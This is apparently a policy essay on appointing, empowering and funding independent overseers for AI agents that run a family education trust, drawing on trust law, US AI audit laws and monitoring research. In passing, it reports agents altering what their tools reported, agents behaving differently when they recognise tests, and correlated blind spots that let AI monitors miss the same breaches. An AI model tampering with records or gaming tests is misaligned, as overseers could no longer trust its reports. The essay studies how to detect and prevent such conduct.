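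The next review covered the part of Anthropic's August report about misalignment, the risk that its models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but more because its models had limited capabilities than because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

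Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the published report, however carefully, would probably have been too confident in the monitoring. A beneficiary who receives a trustee's accounts with some pages missing is in a similar position, and may not know which pages matter.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say its comments led only to small changes that did not affect their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a trustee who could veto the auditor's report would have too much power over what beneficiaries learn, even if the trustee never used the veto.

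The terms were better for a third review, of the risk from AI systems that speed up AI research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removal and whether the missing material was important to the findings. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but it thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July.

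### Breaches that hurt someone who cannot complain

The experiments by Google, Goel and colleagues, and Srinivasan and colleagues used training tasks, exam questions, and software and consulting work. None had an agent look after property for a small child, an unborn person or someone who didn't know the agent existed. The experiments show that overseers can miss errors, but not whether they miss more when the person harmed can't complain.

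Overseers may be worse at detecting breaches when the people an agent serves cannot speak up. A shopper who receives the wrong phonograph can complain, which gives the overseer a place to start looking, but a three-year-old cannot report that her fund pays too much in fees. An AI reviewer trained on people's feedback has also learned mostly from users who could tell it what they wanted.

Researchers could use an invented education fund to test cheaply how well overseers detect breaches when beneficiaries cannot complain. One group of overseers would get a fund whose beneficiaries are adults who read the accounts and ask questions. Another would get the same fund, but its beneficiaries would be a three-year-old and a child not yet born. Both funds would contain the same false invoice, overpriced investments and overspending on the eldest grandchild. The researchers would count how many of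 these breaches each group found and how long it took. They should run the test with human overseers, AI overseers and both together, because a method that works well when beneficiaries complain may work badly when they are silent.

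## How should an independent overseer for an AI agent be designed?

An overseer can find the education fund's $40,000 mistake only if somebody has appointed her, given her the logs and paid her to read them. American states passed several laws on independent AI auditors in 2026, but those auditors check companies and their systems, and none works for a particular child. A design for her job has to draw on those laws, research proposals, a public office in Wales that represents people not yet born, and trust law. Where nobody has proposed or tried a rule for AI agents, we can only infer one from trust law.

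### Who appoints, removes and pays her

In trust law, the settlor usually chooses the enforcer, a court can replace one who fails, and the fund often pays. Laws on AI auditors leave more of these decisions to the company under audit. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that from 2028 each large developer of advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year to check the developer's compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The developer chooses the auditor and may black out trade secrets and security details before sending the report to the state. Officials have no express right to see the full version.

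California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September, gives the state more say over who does the checking. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an agency must decide by 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations" and how to suspend one for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor records. A verifier may take money from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. A verifier that wants another contract still has a reason to be lenient, and companies don't have to hire one. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that, starting in 2029, a companion law will require auditors who check compliance with state law to register. OpenAI supported both laws, while a software industry group opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

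*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. Agents or operators who review their own work get a 0, another team in the same organisation gets a 1, and an outside firm that the company hires gets a 2. An auditor gets a 3 only if someone other than the company appoints her, pays her and gives her enforceable rights of access. The Illinois auditors would get a 2. An overseer whom the grandmother names in the deed could get a 3, provided the trust company cannot cut the overseer's pay.

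The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales shows why an overseer's funding matters. The Commissioner has a legal duty to act as a "guardian of the interests of future generations" (Minnis, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, 2026). The Commissioner monitors 55 public bodies, including the Welsh ministers, who appoint the Commissioner for a seven-year term. In March 2026, *Fit for the Future?*, a report by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, reported that an accounting problem prevented the office from carrying over reserves to pay for its most serious reviews. The committee called this "unacceptable" and suggested that parliament should eventually appoint and fund the Commissioner itself.

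The education fund's deed should therefore name the overseer and a successor, set her yearly budget, and allow only a court to remove her. The trust company manager who configures the agent should have no part in choosing her. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) recommends a similar separation for businesses, so that the people who design AI agents are not the same people who gain when nobody examines those agents. The other provisions are an inference from trust law. Removing a mediocre overseer through a court would be expensive, so the deed could also limit her to a five-year term that a parent or adult grandchild may renew.

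### Whom she serves

In trust law, a representative can speak for someone only on questions where their interests don't conflict. SB 813 requires verifiers to be independent of the companies they assess, but doesn't specify anyone they must be loyal to. Erskine comes closer to what the education fund needs by suggesting that families with silent trusts ask whether a designated representative with "genuine fiduciary duties" can find out how the trust uses AI.

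The deed could make the overseer responsible to the youngest grandchildren and those not yet born. She can act for everyone when the agent pays the wrong school, because the loss hurts them all. But if the agent recommends funding the eldest grandchild's film degree, she should speak for the younger ones and let his parents speak for him, or let him speak for himself once he is eighteen. The fund will sometimes have to pay for both sides to be represented. This arrangement extends the conflict rules for family representatives to AI agents, and nobody appears to have tried it.

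### What she sees and whether she has to look

Courts decide how much a beneficiary may see, and under the Uniform Directed Trust Act a director and a trustee have no duty to monitor each other unless the deed imposes one. The overseer of an AI agent needs firmer rights to information, because most of the evidence is on the trust company's computers. The deed should give her a live copy of the agent's log, its current instructions and the results of any tests. These records may include a child's school reports and medical letters, so she should also owe a duty of confidentiality.

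A copy of a record is of little use if someone could have changed the original. *Right to History* (2026) finds that existing software for running AI agents controls what they may do but keeps no record that an outsider can check for tampering. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The investigation found that agents had altered what their tools reported in about 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed.

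Hua and colleagues built a partial remedy. After every action, their software computes a short code from all the records so far, signs it and sends it to the user. If anyone later alters a record, the code no longer matches the records. For the education fund, the codes should go to the overseer instead.

Genuine records can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have captured only part of them. In 74 cases, the recording had stopped exactly at the recording tool's size limit. Those records would have passed any test for tampering. The overseer can guard against gaps by comparing the agent's log with the bank's statement, which neither the agent nor the trust company wrote.

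She also needs a duty to carry out checks. The Welsh Commissioner's strongest power is to investigate how a public body takes account of the long term, but in ten years the office has used it only twice. One think tank told the committee that these reviews take a lot of resources and that it was unclear whether they had changed anything. The education fund's deed could require a set number of checks every month and provide the money for them.

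*Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) proposes that AI "audit agents" continuously compare what an agent does with a written statement of what it is meant to do. The audit agents combine models and fixed rules, and are simpler than the agent they watch. This makes constant checking practical, but somebody has to deal with the false alarms.

### What she may judge and stop

Since the Privy Council's decision in *A v C*, a protector who is a fiduciary may judge whether a decision is wise unless the deed says otherwise. The education fund could divide oversight between software and the children's aunt. Hua and colleagues separate rules that software can check, such as a ban on paying a particular account, from rules that need interpretation. Software can enforce a list of approved schools, while the aunt decides whether a course is worth the money. Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI systems collect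 the evidence for an audit, but would require a named person to sign the conclusion and let that person withhold it.

The Welsh Commissioner can advise and recommend but cannot stop anything. According to Minnis, public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow his recommendations, but the Commissioner told the committee that after a formal review they only have to respond. His deputy classed the role as a "promoter", the weakest of three types of commissioner in Wales. The Welsh Language Commissioner, by contrast, can set and enforce standards.

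Several public bodies told the committee that stricter enforcement could damage cooperation and encourage box-ticking. They may be right about a council, which also has to answer to voters and journalists. A trust company that works for a three-year-old faces no such pressure, so its overseer needs more than a right to advise. The committee recommended that the next Welsh government consider letting the Commissioner start legal challenges.

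Courts will often be too slow to stop an AI agent's payments. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a human in the loop has no meaningful control if she arrives after the important change has happened. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that emergency shutdowns and attempts to undo an agent's actions may fail when those actions are irreversible. The overseer should therefore be able to hold a payment before it leaves the account, and to suspend the agent, without asking a judge first.

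Holding one payment need not stop the agent's other work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends software that works out which of an agent's planned actions depend on the one under review and lets the others continue. The agent could pay three children's school fees while the overseer checks the fourth. A hold can still do harm, since a university may give the student's place to someone else. The hold could therefore expire after five working days unless the overseer explains in writing why it should continue. This proposal is an inference from the limits that courts place on protectors.

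### What happens when she disappears or does nothing

In Cayman, a trustee left without a suitable enforcer must get one appointed, if necessary by applying to a court. But the trustee has the least reason of anyone involved to do this quickly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses a related problem in which an AI system's legal guardian vanishes and leaves it an "orphan", with nobody the law can hold responsible.

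Software could restrict the agent automatically if the overseer stopped doing her checks, a solution that trust law never had. She would confirm every month that she had done them. If 30 days passed without a confirmation, the agent would continue paying approved schools but could not add a recipient, make a large payment or change investments. These limits would give the trust company a reason to fill a vacancy quickly. This proposal is also an inference, and the overseer would need a deputy, or a child's tuition might go unpaid because she was in hospital.

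Someone must also be able to act against a bad overseer. In trust law the overseer generally answers to a court, so the parents, the aunt, any adult grandchild and the trust company should be able to ask a judge to remove her.

The overseer's liability needs a limit. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports a warning that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures she had no realistic way to prevent. It would be fair to make her pay for losses she causes by skipping checks the deed requires. But if she also had to pay for every breach she failed to notice, few sensible people would accept the job.

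### How many breaches she would catch

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the education fund's agent makes 2,000 decisions a month and that 0.5 percent of them, or ten, are breaches. The overseer chooses n decisions at random and recognises every breach she reads. If p is the share of decisions that are breaches, her chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Decisions checked in a month | Chance of finding at least one breach | Average number found | Time at three minutes each |
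|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 0.5 | 5 hours |
| 600 | 95% | 3 | 30 hours |

The formula treats each check as an independent draw. With exactly ten breaches and no decision read twice, the chances rise slightly to 40 and 97 percent. If she recognises only four in five of the breaches she reads, they fall to about 33 and 91 percent.

The larger check has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one breach, but on average it leaves seven of the ten undiscovered. She could also reach 95 percent by reading 100 decisions a month for six months. That would be quick enough to catch a repeated breach, such as paying for tutoring that never took place, but far too slow to stop a large payment to a fraudster.

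An AI monitor can read all 2,000 decisions. With improved records, the system that Hua and colleagues built detected at least one violation in 79.8 percent of the test runs that contained any, with a false-positive rate of 7.4 percent. Those figures come from runs on standard tests. If a monitor did equally well on single decisions, each month it would flag eight of the ten breaches and about 147 proper decisions, so only one alert in nineteen would be real. The overseer could still read all 155 alerts in under eight hours and find more than twice as many breaches as she would by reading 600 decisions at random. She should also keep reading a random sample, because the monitor might miss the same kind of breach every month.

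### Why a second AI overseer adds less than expected

Now suppose that two overseers each examine every decision and each miss 20 percent of the breaches. If their misses are independent, a breach gets past both 4 percent of the time. If the misses are correlated, the chance is:

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

Here m is the share of breaches that each overseer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both overseers always miss the same breaches. With a correlation of 0.5, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 percent. If there were ten breaches a month, an average of 1.2 would get past both overseers.

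A correlation of 0.5 between AI models' errors is high but plausible. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences related to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Human annotators were more independent of one another. The nine models together provided about as much information as two independent ones, and the best single model did about as well as the whole panel. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

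*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, instruction style or random starting point for training did not eliminate their shared errors.

How much a third or tenth AI overseer would help depends on why the overseers' errors coincide. Ghanem and Al-Bander model shared blind spots, meaning breaches that every overseer built on the same components will miss. They acknowledge that the same correlation could arise because some breaches are harder to catch than others, in which case extra overseers help more. Both explanations are consistent with two overseers who each miss 20 percent of breaches and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

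| Number of overseers | Missed by all if independent | Missed by all with shared blind spots | Missed by all if some breaches are just harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| 10 | Almost none | 11.1% | 3.4% |

Since the family cannot know which column applies, it should spend its money on a different kind of check, such as a phone call to the school, which doesn't share a model's blind spots. Calculations by Ghanem and Al-Bander also suggest that changing the method helps more than simply hiring outsiders. They estimate that an external firm using the same AI model as the agent it audited would find and report 8.9 percent of the hardest faults the agent had missed. An internal team with a different model, fixed rules and tamper-proof records would report 51.6 percent. These figures depend heavily on assumptions Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, and they exclude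 anything the human auditors might find for themselves. Still, they suggest that an aunt with no ties to the trust company gives the children little protection if she only asks another copy of its AI whether everything is fine.

### Which payments should wait for consent

Checking afterwards works for mistakes that the trust company can correct. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that it will not be enough for irreversible actions, such as sending money, if the remaining risk is unacceptable. But asking for consent to every payment would remove most of the benefit of having an agent, and an employee who approves hundreds of them will probably stop reading. The education fund could divide its decisions like this:

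| Decision | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Usual fees to an approved school | Software checks the recipient and amount | Random sample |
| First payment to anyone new | Overseer confirms the recipient independently | Bank statement check |
| Any payment above $50,000 | Aunt judges whether it is good for the children | Overseer receives the reasons |
| Investment from an approved list | Software checks the charge and the size of the holding | Comparison with similar funds |
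| Refusal of a family's request | Nothing | Overseer sees every refusal within a week |
| Change to the agent's model, instructions or logging | Overseer consents | Repeat of standard tests |

Requiring consent for new recipients would have stopped the $40,000 payment, and the $50,000 limit refers the decision about the film degree to the aunt. Refusals need their own review because a veto cannot help a child whose tutoring the agent never approved. The last row matters most because a badly worded instruction can affect every decision until somebody notices it, while a mistaken payment happens once.

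If 15 decisions a month need consent and each takes 20 minutes, they would add five hours to the overseer's monthly work. Including the time to review the AI monitor's alerts and a random sample of 100, she would work about 18 hours a month. At $100 an hour, this would cost roughly $21,000 a year, which is 0.2 percent of the fund and less than half of what the agent's overpriced investments were costing.

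A family with a $60,000 fund could not afford this. Even a tenth of the work would cost 3.6 percent of the fund each year. Small funds would have to share an overseer, who could examine one trust company's agent on behalf of several hundred families. She would know less about each child, so she would be better at checking whether the agent followed the rules than at deciding whether a course was worthwhile.

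### Where an AI agent is unlike a trustee

Much of trust law's effect comes from deterrence. A human trustee who knows that someone may read the accounts has a reason to behave well all year, even if nobody reads them. An AI agent has no assets or reputation to lose, so the possibility of a random check won't by itself make it more careful. That possibility may lead the trust company to test the agent better. If the company doesn't, the overseer protects the children only from the breaches she catches, so she needs to check more than she would with a human trustee.

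Courts are also too slow. If a judge took six weeks to hear an urgent application, the education fund's agent would make about 2,800 more decisions in the meantime. An AI agent's overseer therefore has to stop the agent first and defend her decision later, whereas an enforcer can usually sue and wait for an order. That gives her more immediate power than most enforcers have, and more opportunity to misuse it.

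Replacing the agent may achieve less than replacing a trustee. A new trustee has a different character and habits, but a new agent built on the same model will probably repeat the old one's mistakes. If the overseer uses that model too, she may not notice them. The same flaw could also affect thousands of other families on the same day, while a single dishonest trustee almost never harms so many.

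An AI agent can leave a log of every action, while a human trustee may record the reasons for a decision in only a few lines of minutes. The overseer can search the agent's whole log for patterns. This advantage depends on the log being complete and unaltered.

She can also test the agent hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, and repeat the tests whenever the trust company updates the model. Nobody can rerun a human trustee's decision from last March to find out whether he would have paid the same false invoice if it had named a different school. The tests are imperfect because the agent may behave differently if it recognises them, but trust law never had any such experiment.

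Suspension is also faster. Removing the trustees in a family dispute can take years, but the trust company can switch off its agent in seconds without proving that anyone behaved badly. The school fees will still be due in September, so the company needs staff who know how to pay them by hand. If it has dismissed everyone who used to do this work, the overseer will hesitate to use her strongest power.

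On balance, trust law is a better guide to whom the overseer should serve and who should be able to remove her than to how she should do her daily work. A trust's enforcer can wait for signs of trouble because other people are usually watching. An AI agent's overseer can't rely on that, so she needs automatic limits, tests and the power to stop payments.

### Better-trained agents

The strongest alternative to an independent overseer is to build agents that make fewer mistakes. Erickson argues that conversational AI systems should act in their users' best interests, and that when they have a conflict of interest, they should disclose it, remove it or refuse to help. If developers could reduce the education fund's breaches from ten a month to one, the children would gain more than from a reviewer who found three of the ten. The improvement would also help families who could never afford an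 overseer.

If an agent breaches its mandate once in every 2,000 decisions, a random check of 100 decisions has only about a 5 percent chance of finding a breach. For a 95 percent chance, the overseer would have to read about 6,000 decisions, which is three months of the agent's work. As agents improve, random checks find fewer breaches for the time they take, so the overseer should spend more time on tests and on reviewing large payments. Someone independent still has to confirm the developer's figures.

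### Liability and insurance

Making the trust company pay for mistakes gives it a reason to prevent them, and the law already requires it to pay for many breaches of trust. Recovering money from the agent's supplier is harder. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped their liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the trust company paid $3,000 a month for its agent, the cap would be $36,000, less than the one payment to the wrong school.

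Hua and colleagues propose "verifiable agent insurance", in which the supplier promises that its agent will follow certain rules, such as paying only approved recipients, and backs that promise with a deposit it cannot simply take back. A user who spots a violation posts a small bond and makes a claim. The supplier then has three days to give the records to an independent verifier. If the records show a violation, or the supplier fails to produce them, the user receives a fixed sum.

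Hua and colleagues built a working version and tested it with 16 claims. It is quicker than a lawsuit, and a supplier gains nothing by losing the evidence. But it covers only rules that software can check, and it relies on the user to notice the breach, which a three-year-old can't do and the trust company may prefer not to do. The system pays whoever is registered as the claimant, so the deed could require the company to register the overseer and direct any payment to the fund. That change is an inference, but with it, insurance would give the overseer something useful to enforce.

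An outside check should not shield anyone from liability. An early version of SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let courts presume a developer had taken reasonable care if a private body had certified its model. The final law makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive. The education fund should follow the same rule, so that the overseer's approval of a payment doesn't excuse the trust company for failing to check the payment itself.

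### Public regulators and a wider right to sue

A regulator could protect more families than any private overseer. If one model pays false invoices for 10,000 trusts, a regulator might see the pattern and order a correction for all of them, at no cost to the children. The new state laws could help build the necessary expertise. Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, reports that Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot scheme. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license the auditors itself.

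Regulators are less likely to notice a problem in one family. An Illinois audit could confirm that a developer follows its safety framework without revealing that the education fund's agent spends too much on the eldest grandchild. State charity offices already struggle to examine the charities on their registers, so there is little reason to expect an AI regulator to read one family's accounts. Regulators seem better suited to testing models and licensing overseers, leaving the overseers to check individual funds.

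Letting more people sue costs almost nothing until someone sues, and it avoids relying on one overseer who may be lazy or too friendly with the trust company. But in Wales, campaigners told the Senedd committee that nobody had successfully used the future generations law to challenge a public body's decision. Caer Smyth, an academic who gave evidence, thought a court could enforce some of the law's duties, but mainly those about how public bodies make decisions rather than what they decide.

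The education fund's deed can be more precise. It can limit what the agent may pay, cap investment charges and reserve a share of the fund for the youngest, so that a judge has definite terms to enforce. Any adult relative could then sue over a breach, but they would need to know about it. The overseer could therefore send each of them a two-page summary every year comparing the fund's charges with those of similar funds.
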